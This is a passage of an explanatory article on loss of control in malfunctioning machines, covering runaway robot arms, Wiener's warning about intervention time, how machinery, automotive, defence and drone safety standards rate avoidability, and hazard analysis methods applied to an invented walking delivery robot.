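# Loss of control of malfunctioning machines, compared with ordinary mechanical accidents

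## What it means for a machine to escape its operators' control

In machine safety, loss of control is a state in which a machine keeps acting and its operators cannot correct or stop it in time to prevent harm. Engineers distinguish it from an ordinary mechanical accident, in which a known hazard, such as a worn part, a crushing point or a dropped load, hurts someone in a way that a designer could foresee. For robots, cars, aircraft and other powered machines that regulate their own motion, the distinction affects how designers search for dangers and which safeguards they fit. It also underlies a common belief that a machine out of control is more alarming than one that merely breaks. Injury records and experiments can test that belief only once it is clear what control is and how a machine can escape it.

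### The control loop and the operator above it

A machine that regulates its own motion usually does so through a feedback loop. The controlled process is the physical thing being regulated, such as the elbow joint of a factory robot. A sensor measures the joint's angle. The controller, now typically a computer, compares that reading with the desired angle and calculates a command, which the actuator (here an electric motor) turns into force to move the joint. This cycle repeats many times a second. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, distinguishes servo robots, which have this loop, from nonservo robots, which have no feedback and move between mechanical stops and limit switches.

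*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides on accident analysis, divides the controller into two parts. The process model is the controller's representation of the state of the process, and the control algorithm uses it to select a command. Thomas describes the process model as "beliefs", though in a robot joint it may be a single stored number, the last angle the sensor reported. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, equates a human controller's process model with a mental model and the control algorithm with operating procedures.

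The human operator is also a controller. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) includes diagrams that place the operator above the automated controllers, which are in turn above the physical process. The operator therefore runs a slower loop around the fast automatic one, watching the arm, comparing its behavior with what it should be doing, and changing its target or stopping it. This outer loop requires accurate information about the machine and a way for commands to reach the motor. In normal operation, those commands go through the automatic controller, so an operator's correction may have to pass through the same component that is making the error.

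### Two faults in one robot arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a five-kilogram casting across a work cell when its worn gripper pads lose their hold. The casting falls a metre and a half in just over half a second, and the fall gives it about 74 joules of energy. It also keeps the speed it had from the arm, so it lands further away than if the arm had been still. The robot can't add energy to the casting after losing its grip, and an engineer can calculate beforehand where a part might land and fence off the area. OSHA classifies gripper failures and released parts as mechanical accidents and lists control errors separately.

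Now leave the gripper sound and let the position sensor fail. A simple controller follows this rule:

command = gain × (target − measured position)

The difference in brackets is the error, and the gain is a fixed number that sets how strongly the motor responds to it. The loop works because movement reduces the error. If the command is a speed, the gain is 2 per second, and the target is 30 degrees, an arm starting at zero first moves at 60 degrees per second. At 20 degrees, the error is 10 degrees and the speed is 20 degrees per second. At 30 degrees, both are zero.

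If the position reading sticks at zero, the error stays at 30 degrees wherever the arm is, so the command stays at 60 degrees per second. The arm passes its target after half a second and would reach 120 degrees after two seconds, unless it hit a mechanical limit or an obstacle, or somebody cut the power. The control loop cannot stop the arm, because the command can fall to zero only if the reading changes.

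A sensor that reverses the sign of its reading is worse. If the target is 30 degrees and the arm is at 10, the sensor reports −10, and the error is calculated as 40 instead of 20. Moving toward the target now increases the measured error, so the arm speeds up. It is moving at 120 degrees per second when it passes the target and 240 when it reaches the 90-degree position. In theory this growth is exponential, but in a real joint the motor reaches its top speed and stays there. Even an arm set to stay at zero is unsafe, because after a nudge of one degree the motor drives it further away, and the deviation doubles about every third of a second.

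In *Fault Detection and Fault Tolerance in Robotics*, Visinsky, Walker and Cavallaro ran the frozen-sensor case on a computer model of an arm with four links. Their control rule added a second gain to the one above, acting on the error in speed. The target kept moving along its planned path while the reading stayed frozen, and the torque rose with the gap until the joint, in their words, "swings wildly off course". The other joints strayed too, because the controller works out each joint's torque from the positions of all of them. They also considered a motor that locks while its sensors keep working. In that case the joint stops, the readings remain correct and the other joints carry on. They judged a locked motor less critical than a frozen sensor in most cases. Their model left out friction and gravity, so it is a poor guide to how far or how fast a real arm would swing, but the ranking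 is still useful.

Whether a real motor runs away depends partly on its drive. Galil, a maker of motion controllers, warns that losing the encoder (the usual position sensor) can make brush motors and some brushless ones run away, but reports that this does not happen with its own sinusoidal drives. Its recovery procedure begins by setting every gain to zero, which in the rule above makes the command zero whatever the sensor reads. Hashimoto and Paul (1988) state that a robot becomes uncontrollable if a joint has only one sensor and that sensor fails. In the NASA memorandum *Robot Position Sensor Fault Tolerance*, Aldridge (1997) found that this failure had still received little attention, although position sensors are arguably the most important sensors in a robot. The usual response had been simply to add a backup sensor.

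### The marks of lost control

The casting has only the energy it had at release, while the arm draws more for as long as the fault lasts. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a Japanese government study, called such unpredictable motion "runaway" and warned that the danger remains while the power is on.

People nearby also do not expect the motion. By contrast, a press can do terrible damage to a hand while closing where it always does. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general design standard of the International Organization for Standardization, similarly distinguishes hazards that are permanently present in normal use from hazards that appear unexpectedly. But it counts a piece thrown off by a breakage among the unexpected hazards, so surprise alone does not amount to loss of control.

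Loss of control is complete when the operator's commands fail or come too late. A runaway arm still has a motor, a controller and an operator whose job is to direct it, but the commands no longer work. This differs from a dropped casting, which is beyond anyone's command from the moment it leaves the gripper. A late command can be as bad as one that fails outright. Visinsky and colleagues found that even a healthy arm lags well behind its target at the start of a movement. An alarm threshold wide enough to tolerate that lag took several computing steps to register a dead sensor, and by then the arm was off course or had damaged itself. *Fault-Tolerant Feedback System for Robot Control* (1999) describes a system meant to prevent "robot-arm runaways" and reports faster detection, which reduces uncontrolled motion before the shutdown.

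A runaway is powered motion or action that nobody commanded and that continues until something outside the faulty control loop ends it. Loss of control also depends on whether the operators can stop the machine in time. If a robot arm swings for half a second in an empty cell before a technician hits the stop button, the arm has run away, but its operators have not lost control of it in the sense used here. An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine's hazardous action at once. ISO specifies that a single human action should trigger it, and only some emergency stops also cut the power. A safe state is a condition in which the machine no longer endangers anyone. For a robot arm this is usually standstill, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state that simple.

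### Control can fail while every part works

A broken part, such as a dead sensor, can cause loss of control, but so can a reversed sign in a machine whose parts all work. *Troubleshooting Based on the Operation and Conditions of the Servomotor*, from a drive maker's manual, lists among its possible causes of trouble wiring mistakes and an encoder whose counting direction does not match the motor's forward direction. A technician who tested that encoder and motor separately on a bench would pass both, because the fault is in the connection between them.

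The idea of breakage is even harder to apply to software. ISO defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. A program does not wear out, but it can be wrong from the start or run in circumstances it was not designed for.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, builds on this by treating safety as a problem of control, of which preventing component failures is only a part. One of the accidents it uses to make the case is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could shut off the descent engines at once. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements omitted it, and the programmers had set that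 part of the program to start early to spread the processor's load. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This was a control failure but not a runaway, since the harm came from a command to stop the engines.

Thomas describes a case closer to runaway. In September 2008 the crew of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina tried to abandon a takeoff. An exploding tyre had damaged sensors on the landing gear, and from their signals the computer classed the aircraft as airborne. When the pilots commanded reverse thrust, the computer rejected the command and increased forward thrust. The tyre and sensors had failed, but the thrust control operated exactly as its designers intended, based on a false process model.

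A general diagram of the control loop, hosted by Japan's information-technology promotion agency (IPA), also lists component failure as only one of several problems, alongside late feedback, missing feedback, a wrong process model and an inadequate algorithm. Leveson and Thomas chose their cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often.

None of this requires the machine to have a motive, and an arm that sweeps past its target is not resisting anyone. Engineers easily slip into the language of purpose, as when Visinsky and colleagues write that their simulated computer "keeps trying harder and harder". That phrase describes the subtraction and multiplication in the rule above.

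### What loss of control is not

Unexpected start-up is the hazard most similar to runaway. *Safety of machinery* (2017), ISO's standard on the subject, defines start-up as a change from rest to motion, or the switching-on of a machine, and calls it unexpected when the surprise puts people at risk. It can be caused by a fault in the control system, a touch on a control or sensor at the wrong moment, the return of power after a cut, or an outside influence such as wind or gravity. The term concerns how motion begins, whereas runaway concerns whether the control loop can still stop it. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a worker who climbed onto a conveyor to remove a badly machined part while the loading robot stood still, waiting for a signal. A limit switch apparently tripped and sent that signal, and the arm pinned the worker by the back. ISO remarks that automation has made it harder to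 equate "stopped" with "at rest", which can lead to accidents like this one.

In operator error, the machine correctly carries out a wrong command. OSHA names pressing the wrong control on the robot's handheld programming unit as a frequent mistake, but considers overfamiliarity the greater problem, because people who know the arm's routine put themselves in its way. Operator error is harder to distinguish when a machine's design misleads its operators. When a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. Leveson and Thomas recount that the pilots expected the reversers to work as always and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment. The engines responded as commanded, but the pilots were wrong about what the aircraft was doing, and had good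 reason to be, given how it normally behaved.

In aviation, "loss of control" means an aircraft's unintended departure from controlled flight, as in a stall or a spin. The category is defined by what happens to the flight path, whatever the cause, so it includes cases caused by icing, mishandling and worn parts. Even a glider with no engine can lose control in this sense. Writers on AI policy have since given the phrase a wider meaning.

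### Wiener's warning about time

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people's commands to a machine may come too late. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, disputes the popular assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. Wiener argued that people may be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour in principle, but only after the machine has finished, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before stopping.

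A working off switch is not enough either. Wiener pointed out that human action is itself feedback action, and a person needs information to know when to use the switch. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The operator is then in the same position as the controller with the frozen encoder.

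He therefore warned that if people use a machine with which "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because its action is too fast and irrevocable, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples is the sorcerer's apprentice, who is nearly drowned by a broom that keeps fetching water. Another is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Anyone could switch the factory off, but its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

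Wiener's machines differ from the swinging arm in that they correctly carry out the wrong instructions, while the arm has the right target but a false reading. He also had no accident to cite. His best real example was a draughts-playing program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His point about time scales is easier to test, since it only requires comparing how long the machine takes to do harm with how long a person takes to notice, decide and act. In the worked example above, the arm with the frozen sensor was past its target in half a second.

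## How safety standards rate a hazard by whether people can avert it

Engineers apply something like Wiener's point about time when they use safety standards to decide how reliable a safeguard must be. Under most of these standards, an engineer estimates how badly a hazard could hurt someone, how often people come near it, and whether anyone could still avert the harm once it has begun to develop. If two hazards are equal in severity and exposure, the one that people cannot avert needs the more reliable safeguard. This supports treating loss of control as worse than an ordinary mechanical accident, but only when it makes harm harder to avert. The ratings depend on the chance of escape rather than the kind of fault, so a machine that obeys every command can rate as badly as a runaway.

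Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, condense the method of the main machinery standard into a product:

risk = severity × probability of a harmful event × probability of not avoiding the harm

A hazard that people escape nine times in ten carries a tenth of the risk of an equally severe and frequent hazard that nobody escapes.

### The risk graph for machinery

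That standard, ISO 13849-1, covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens the gate of its cell. Engineers call each protective task, such as stopping the robot, a safety function. In a survey of Nordic safety specialists and designers by Malm and colleagues, 69% of the 70 people who answered the question used this standard's method, more than used any other.

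Engineers use the risk graph, a decision tree with three branching points, to determine how reliable a safety function must be. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), explains how it works. Severity is S1 if the injury would normally heal and S2 if it would be permanent or fatal. Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the machine's operating time there, and F1 otherwise. The possibility of avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under certain conditions and P2 if escape is scarcely possible.

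The three answers determine the required performance level, from a to e. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The figures in brackets give that limit per million hours of operation.

| Severity and exposure | Escape possible (P1) | Escape scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, seldom exposed | a (100) | b (10) |
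| Slight injury, often exposed | b (10) | c (3) |
| Serious injury, seldom exposed | c (3) | d (1) |
| Serious injury, often exposed | d (1) | e (0.1) |

Only avoidability changes along a row. When the hazard is harder to avoid, the maximum allowed rate of dangerous failures falls by a factor of ten in the top and bottom rows and by about three in the middle two. In the bottom row, it falls from one in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running, to one in ten million. These limits apply to the safeguard, so the gripper or position sensor that causes the hazard can fail much more often, as long as the safeguard then works.

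For years engineers had little help in choosing between P1 and P2. The 2023 edition of the standard added five factors to guide the choice. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) lists them with thresholds. A part gets the worst grade for speed if it moves faster than 1 metre per second or reaches the person in under a second. It gets the best grade if it moves slower than 0.25 metres per second or takes at least three seconds to reach the person. The engineer also grades the room to escape, whether people can perceive the danger, the skill of the users and the complexity of the work. One worst grade or three middle grades are enough for P2. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, only speed, space and perception can justify P2 on their own.

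The engineer must also ignore any help from the control system, since it could be what has failed. DGUV gives the example of a pair of rollers that normally turn so as to push the operator's hand away from the gap between them. A control fault could reverse them, and they would then draw the hand in. The reversed sensor in the robot arm is the same sort of fault. Scoring avoidance therefore involves considering a small loss-of-control scenario, even for quite ordinary machines.

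### Scoring the casting and the arm

Suppose a worker reaches into the robot cell every ten minutes, and either the dropped casting or the swinging arm could injure them permanently. Both hazards then score S2 and F2.

The arm with the frozen sensor turns at 60 degrees per second. If the gripper is one metre from the joint, it travels at 1.05 metres per second, just over the threshold. The hazard is therefore rated P2, and the required level is e. The reversed sensor would make the gripper move even faster.

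In the simplest case, the casting does not score P1, because it falls for only about half a second and reaches more than five metres per second. A worker directly underneath has no better chance of avoiding it than a worker in the arm's path has of avoiding the arm, so both hazards require level e.

The casting is rated P1 only if it gives some warning before it falls. If the worn pads let it creep visibly for four seconds first, and a trained worker has room to step back, then time, space and perception all get the best grade, and the required level drops to d. On those assumptions, the ratings of the two hazards differ only in avoidability. A safety function that keeps the loaded gripper away from the worker may fail dangerously up to once in a million hours, while one that cuts the arm's power when the worker reaches in must be ten times more reliable. If the worker visited the cell only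 once a shift, the required levels would be c and d, and the second function would need to be only three times more reliable than the first.

A fence around the casting's landing area helps, but it doesn't make the casting any easier to dodge. DGUV allows engineers to count a mechanical guard like this as effective if it works independently of the control system.

A hazard can score P2 even when nothing has escaped control. DGUV gives the example of a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper, whose operator lines up each stack by hand under the blade. Everyone knows where the blade will fall, but it and the bar that clamps the paper drop too fast for anyone to pull back, so the machine scores S2, F2 and P2, and all six of its safety functions need level e. The knife can also cut a hand when it is at rest, but the operator can avoid it and the wound would generally heal. For this hazard, a mechanical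 link that keeps the knife behind the clamping bar is enough protection, without any safety function.

### What a driver can still do

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a controllability score because the driver of a faulty car can only steer or brake, whereas a worker can step back from a machine. The score estimates whether the driver could avoid the harm by reacting in time. It assumes an average driver in suitable condition with normal training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The classes run from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

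Engineers combine the controllability class with a severity class up to S3, for injuries that people may not survive, and an exposure class up to E4. Exposure means how common the dangerous driving situation is, not how often the part fails. The result is an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. In the grid reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a hazard with the highest severity and exposure gets level B at C1, level C at C2 and level D at C3. Adding the three class numbers gives the same results as the grid, with a total of 7 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C, 10 for D and anything lower for QM.

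Scores can be added even though the risk formula multiplies if each class stands for a multiple of the one below, because the scores then behave like logarithms. ISO 25119, a related standard for farm machinery, gives figures that Malm and colleagues reproduce. In class C1 fewer than one person in 100 fails to control the situation, and in C2 fewer than one in 10. The standard's exposure classes are also mostly ten times apart, for instance 0.1 to 1% of operating time and then 1 to 10%. One step in either score therefore means roughly a tenfold change in risk and moves the requirement by one level.

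Controllability affects the safety requirement much more in ISO 26262 than in the machinery standard. A score of C0 takes even a potentially fatal hazard out of the ISO 26262 process, so at the highest severity and exposure, the rating of the driver's ability to control the hazard can move the requirement across the entire scale. On the machinery standard's risk graph, the rating of whether people can avoid the hazard moves the requirement by one level, and a potentially fatal hazard never falls below level c. Malm and colleagues doubt that good avoidability should be able to reduce a severe risk to a low one.

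The same study used examples from a standard for earth-moving machinery as test cases, and they show that a runaway can rate quite low. In one, a compact machine starts to drive off while its lever is in neutral. The driver is in the cab, still has a brake and will use it by instinct, and the example is rated only b. In another, which is rated c, a loader's boom moves without a command while someone may be greasing it, and that person would find it very difficult to get away in time.

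The scheme works poorly for self-driving cars, because there may be no driver to react. According to the 2018 paper, controllability should generally rise to C3 once the automation reaches level 3, at which the system drives under certain conditions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the score "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. If every hazard gets C3, only severity and exposure distinguish one hazard from another. Researchers studying automated lane centring for the US Department of Transportation noted that some hazards can get different levels depending on the malfunction and the degree of automation. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid think automation challenges the idea that human control is the main way to contain a hazard.

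*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to keep rating whether harm can be averted, but with two new measures. Transferability would rate the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safer mode. Predictability would rate how well the people around the vehicle can anticipate what it will do. This second measure would bring the standard closer to the machinery graph, which considers whether the person in danger can avoid the harm.

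### Software that leaves no time to intervene

Military engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick, but they have no comparable failure rate for a program to enter in the formula. Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of its causes. Traditionally, they therefore enter software failure as a certainty unless they have evidence for a lower figure, according to slides hosted by NDIA, the US defence industry's association.

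The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, therefore replaces the missing probability with a ranking of the software's authority. According to LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools, users of the standard assign each software function to one of five control categories and one of four severity categories. A matrix converts the pair into a criticality index, which determines the level of rigour, the minimum set of safety tasks that developers must carry out on that software.

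A table hosted by NDIA defines the top category, autonomous, as software that controls potentially dangerous hardware "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention" by anything that could prevent the accident. Semi-autonomous software controls similar hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to work. The three lower categories are redundant fault-tolerant software, software that only influences a decision, and software with no bearing on safety.

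Whether a program counts as "autonomous" here depends on whether a person can intervene in time, and has little to do with how sophisticated the program is. The few lines of code that shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines would fit the definition, since nobody could have reversed the command in the seconds before impact. If an officer reviewed each plan before anyone acted on it, even an elaborate planning program would fall outside the definition.

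This is the closest any of these standards comes to rating loss of control directly. The categories rank programs by how much authority they have, which helps a developer decide which ones need more scrutiny. They don't measure risk, so they can't be used to estimate how many accidents a program will cause.

### Drones and a single central hazard

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drones comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. It centers on one hazard, a drone operation out of control, and most of the assessment concerns what the drone might then hit. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) assigns each operation one of six specific assurance and integrity levels (SAILs), numbered I to VI, each with its own safety objectives. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the European Union's version, ties each level to a maximum allowable rate of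 loss of control.

"Loss of control" has a broader meaning in SORA than in machine safety. It includes a drone that drops straight down with a dead battery, although such a drone behaves more like the casting than the arm.

The assessor begins with the ground risk. *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, describes this as the risk that the drone strikes a person, for example after a loss of control. The ground risk class rises with the drone's size and speed and with the density of the population below. CAA Norway lists ways the operator can then lower the class. Flying only where and when fewer people are around can lower it by one or two points, as can a device that softens the impact. The class also falls if people below are likely to be under a roof. The air risk is rated from a to d, according to how often the drone would encounter other aircraft.

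A grid then combines the ground risk and the air risk to set the required level. An operation with a ground risk of 6 and an air risk of b needs level V. If the operator restricts the flights and fits a parachute, and each measure lowers the ground risk by one point, the ground risk falls to 4 and the operation needs only level III. In the busiest airspace, the same measures don't lower the required level, because an air risk of d requires level VI whatever the ground risk. Operations with a ground risk above 7 fall outside SORA and into the certified category.

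Even a method built entirely around loss of control allows a high rate of it at the lower levels. In a comment on EASA guidance, the aerospace company Safran gave the baseline for level II as one loss of control per 100 flight hours. A regulator can accept that rate where few people are below the aircraft. In controlled airspace, the target is one mid-air collision per billion flight hours.

Containment deals with drones that keep flying, and one way to provide it is a system that terminates the flight. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a paper from the British drone industry's association, defines a flyaway as a flight that leaves its intended volume through loss of control and ends outside it. Version 2.5 of SORA requires the assessor to consider the people in neighbouring areas when deciding how strong the containment must be. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment*,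 a slide deck on the draft, nevertheless describes the containment requirement as lower than before.

SORA does not score a bystander's chance of dodging. In terms of the risk formula, it sets the probability of not avoiding the harm close to one and deals with the other factors. This makes the estimated frequency of the event very important. ARPAS-UK reports a clear consensus among manufacturers and operators that the assumed flyaway probabilities are unrealistic and not based on real data. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but better data would show whether they are right.

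### How far assessors agree

Avoidability strongly affects the ratings in these methods, so it matters whether two engineers give the same hazard the same score. Malm and colleagues tested this by giving 17 assessors nine hazards from one robot cell and 19 others nine hazards from mobile machines. Each assessor rated their nine hazards under ISO 13849-1 and again under a second machinery standard, IEC 62061.

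Two of the robot hazards resemble the casting and the arm. In one, the robot drops a two-kilogram product on an operator who has come in to inspect it. In the other, the robot moves during the inspection and hits the operator, or makes them step back and fall. The ratings under ISO 13849-1 were as follows.

| Required level | Dropped product | Moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| e | 2 assessors | 5 assessors |
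| d | 3 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 3 |
| b | 6 | 3 |
| a | 3 | 1 |
| Reference rating by two experts | e | d |

The assessors gave both hazards, the moving robot and the dropped product, every possible rating. Ten rated the robot d or e, while five gave the dropped product those ratings, which fits the idea that uncontrolled motion seems worse. But the two experts who supplied the reference ratings ranked the hazards the other way round. Malm and colleagues attribute the assessors' low ratings for the dropped product to a lack of information about the case. The robot was also not clearly out of control, so these results are weak evidence about loss of control but good evidence that the ratings vary.

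The ratings of the compact machine that drives off in neutral suggest something similar. Its reference rating was b, but 16 of the 19 assessors rated it higher, most of them at c. They may have given too little weight to the driver's brake. But assessors tended to rate risks somewhat high in general, so the machine's unprompted movement may not be the reason.

Avoidance scores were also the least consistent when the same people switched standards. For the robot hazards, the rank correlation between average scores under the two standards, where 1 would mean identical order, was 0.90 for severity and 0.92 for exposure. It was only 0.43 for avoidance, which with nine cases could easily be chance. For the mobile machines, the avoidance correlation was higher, at 0.71, but still the lowest of the three. The easier a mobile-machine case was to read, the more assessors matched the reference rating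 under ISO 13849-1, with a correlation of 0.90.

Car makers have the same problem. Synopsys' *What is ASIL* says the classes depend on words such as "usually" and "likely", without making clear whether "usually" avoiding an injury means 60% of the time or 90%. The engineering society SAE has responded with worked examples for steering, braking and other motion controls in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023). For drones, people commenting on an EASA proposal asked how to define "loss of control of operation" and whether every such failure should count as catastrophic.

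An ISO technical report says that "risk assessments are not scientific exercises" and that effort is better spent on reducing risk. But errors are expensive, because for a serious hazard with rare exposure, choosing P2 instead of P1 raises the required level of the control system from c to d. Respondents in the survey by Malm and colleagues estimated that this step adds about 80% to the system's development cost on average, though their answers ranged widely.

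### A rare runaway against frequent drops

A hazard with a stricter rating for each event does not necessarily cause more harm in total, as an invented example shows. A factory has 100 robot cells that each run 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 400,000 hours. An arm runs away while a worker is within reach once every 200,000 hours, and 95% of those workers fail to escape. A casting slips from a gripper above a worker once every 2,000 hours, but it creeps before it falls, and only 5% of those workers fail to step aside. The injuries are equally severe.

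| Invented figures | Runaway arm | Slipping casting |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 2 | 200 |
| Workers who fail to escape | 95% | 5% |
| Injuries per year | 1.9 | 10 |

Each runaway is 19 times as likely to hurt someone as a slipping casting, but castings slip 100 times as often as machines run away, so slips cause about five times as many injuries.

Under the risk graph, the arm would still need the better safeguard. In the 2023 edition, engineers assume by default that the hazardous event will happen. They may lower the requirement by one level if they can document, from reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines, that the event is unlikely. The arm would then have the same requirement as the casting, but never a lower one, however rare runaways became.

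This is defensible as long as nobody reads the levels as a ranking of total harm. Workers avoid the casting in 95% of failures by stepping aside, which is in effect a second safeguard. The circuit that cuts the power is the only safeguard against the arm, so it has to be more reliable. A manager who can afford only one improvement should still spend the money on the grippers.

Even that advice depends on 5% of workers failing to step aside. If only one worker in 200 failed, the castings would cause one injury a year and the arm would be the greater danger. The two hazards are equal when just under one worker in 100 fails, which is almost exactly the boundary between C1 and C2 in the farm-machinery standard. Without measuring how people react, an engineer can only guess which side of that boundary a real hazard falls on.

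## How hazard analysis searches for runaway behaviour

The standards' ratings help only with hazards that somebody has already thought of. Engineers look for hazards before any accident through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. The older methods mostly start from something going wrong, such as a broken part or a flow that departs from its design. The newer method, STPA, starts from commands that would be unsafe in the circumstances, whether or not anything has failed. Outside comparisons only partly support its developers' claim that it finds everything the older methods find and more, because each method tends to miss hazards that another one catches.

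*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews STPA and three older methods (FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP) for nuclear plant control systems. The four methods also work for a much smaller machine.

### A walking robot loses its radio link

Imagine a four-legged, 50-kilogram robot carrying parcels along a crowded pedestrian street at 1.2 metres per second. An operator several kilometres away watches its video and sends it a speed and a direction by radio. The robot's navigation computer receives these commands, checks for obstacles and passes the commands to a leg controller, which moves the legs and keeps the robot upright. The leg controller repeats its last command until it gets a new one. If nothing arrives from the operator for five seconds, the link monitor, a program on the navigation computer, orders a stop.

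If a legged robot loses the link to its operator while walking among shoppers, it keeps going and the operator cannot stop it. Cutting the power automatically would make it collapse, possibly onto a child, so its safe state is to stand still and then sit down.

### FMEA: one part at a time

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the machine's parts and works out how and why each could fail, and what the failure would do to the whole machine. Many analysts then rank the failures. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number of up to 125. Part of the table for the walking robot might look like this, with invented scores.

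| Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link monitor never orders a stop | Robot walks on after losing its link | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Knee motor seizes | Robot falls, perhaps onto someone | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Navigation computer freezes | Robot repeats its last command indefinitely | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Radio receiver dies | Robot walks on for five seconds, then stops | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

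The frozen computer and the dead link monitor both lead to a runaway, so FMEA can find runaways that begin with a broken part. The link monitor gets the highest number because nobody would notice that it had died until the link dropped. The resulting design requirement is a daily test in which staff cut the link and check that the robot stops.

A low overall score can hide a severe hazard. Sulaman and colleagues considered an attacker who impersonates a measuring device in a car's collision-avoidance system. They gave this the maximum severity score, but its overall score was only 15 because they judged it very unlikely. For the walking robot, a bigger problem is that FMEA examines failures one at a time, so the table doesn't show whether one failure would disable several protections at once.

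### Fault trees: backwards from the harm

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the harm, here the robot walking into somebody after losing its link, and works back through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The analyst keeps dividing the causes until only basic events remain, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner explain in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). Finally, the analyst finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the harm.

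One cut set for the walking robot has three events: the link drops, the link monitor fails to act, and the obstacle sensors miss a person. Suppose the link drops once in 100 hours, the link monitor fails in one drop out of 1,000, and the sensors miss one person in 50. If the street is so crowded that somebody is always in the way, the collision rate from this combination is:

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000,000 hours

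The multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent, and in this design they are not, because the link monitor and the obstacle detection both run on the navigation computer. If that computer freezes, the operator's commands no longer get through, both protections stop working, and the leg controller keeps repeating its last command. The freeze is therefore a single-member cut set. If it happens once in 100,000 hours, it causes 50 times as many collisions as the three-event combination, although it ranked below a seized knee in the FMEA table.

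The remedy is to give the leg controller its own timer, which stops the robot if the navigation computer sends nothing for a fifth of a second. This timer is an independent safeguard, meaning it can stop the robot without relying on the frozen computer.

### HAZOP: guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) also dates from the early 1960s and comes from the chemical industry. A facilitator leads a team through the design, and the team applies a set of guide words to each flow in it, such as the liquid in a pipe. Each guide word suggests a way the flow could deviate from the designers' intent. For the walking robot, the relevant flow is the operator's speed command.

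| Guide word | Deviation | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No | No command arrives, so the robot repeats the last one | Stop when commands cease |
| More | A garbled message asks for 3 metres per second | Leg controller refuses any speed above 1.2 |
| Late | A delayed "walk" command arrives after the robot has stopped and someone has come up to it | Each command carries its time of sending, and the robot discards old ones |
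| Reverse | The robot walks backwards, where it has no obstacle sensors | Fit rear sensors or forbid walking backwards |

Using the guide word "late", analysts find a hazard that does not obviously belong in a list of broken parts. The radio delivers the message correctly, but at a time when the message is dangerous.

According to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), a weakness of HAZOP is that its users look for deviations from the intended design and assume that the design itself does not cause accidents. The link monitor's five-second wait is part of the design, so strictly speaking it is not a deviation, though an alert team might still question it.

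### STPA: unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004. This four-step method applies the *STPA Handbook*'s view of safety as a control problem.

The analyst first lists the losses that matter to the people concerned, such as injury to a passer-by, and then the hazards that could lead to them. The walking robot has at least three hazards:

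- H1: the robot moves into a person.
- H2: the robot falls or sits down on a person.
- H3: the robot stands still in a dangerous place, such as a tramline.

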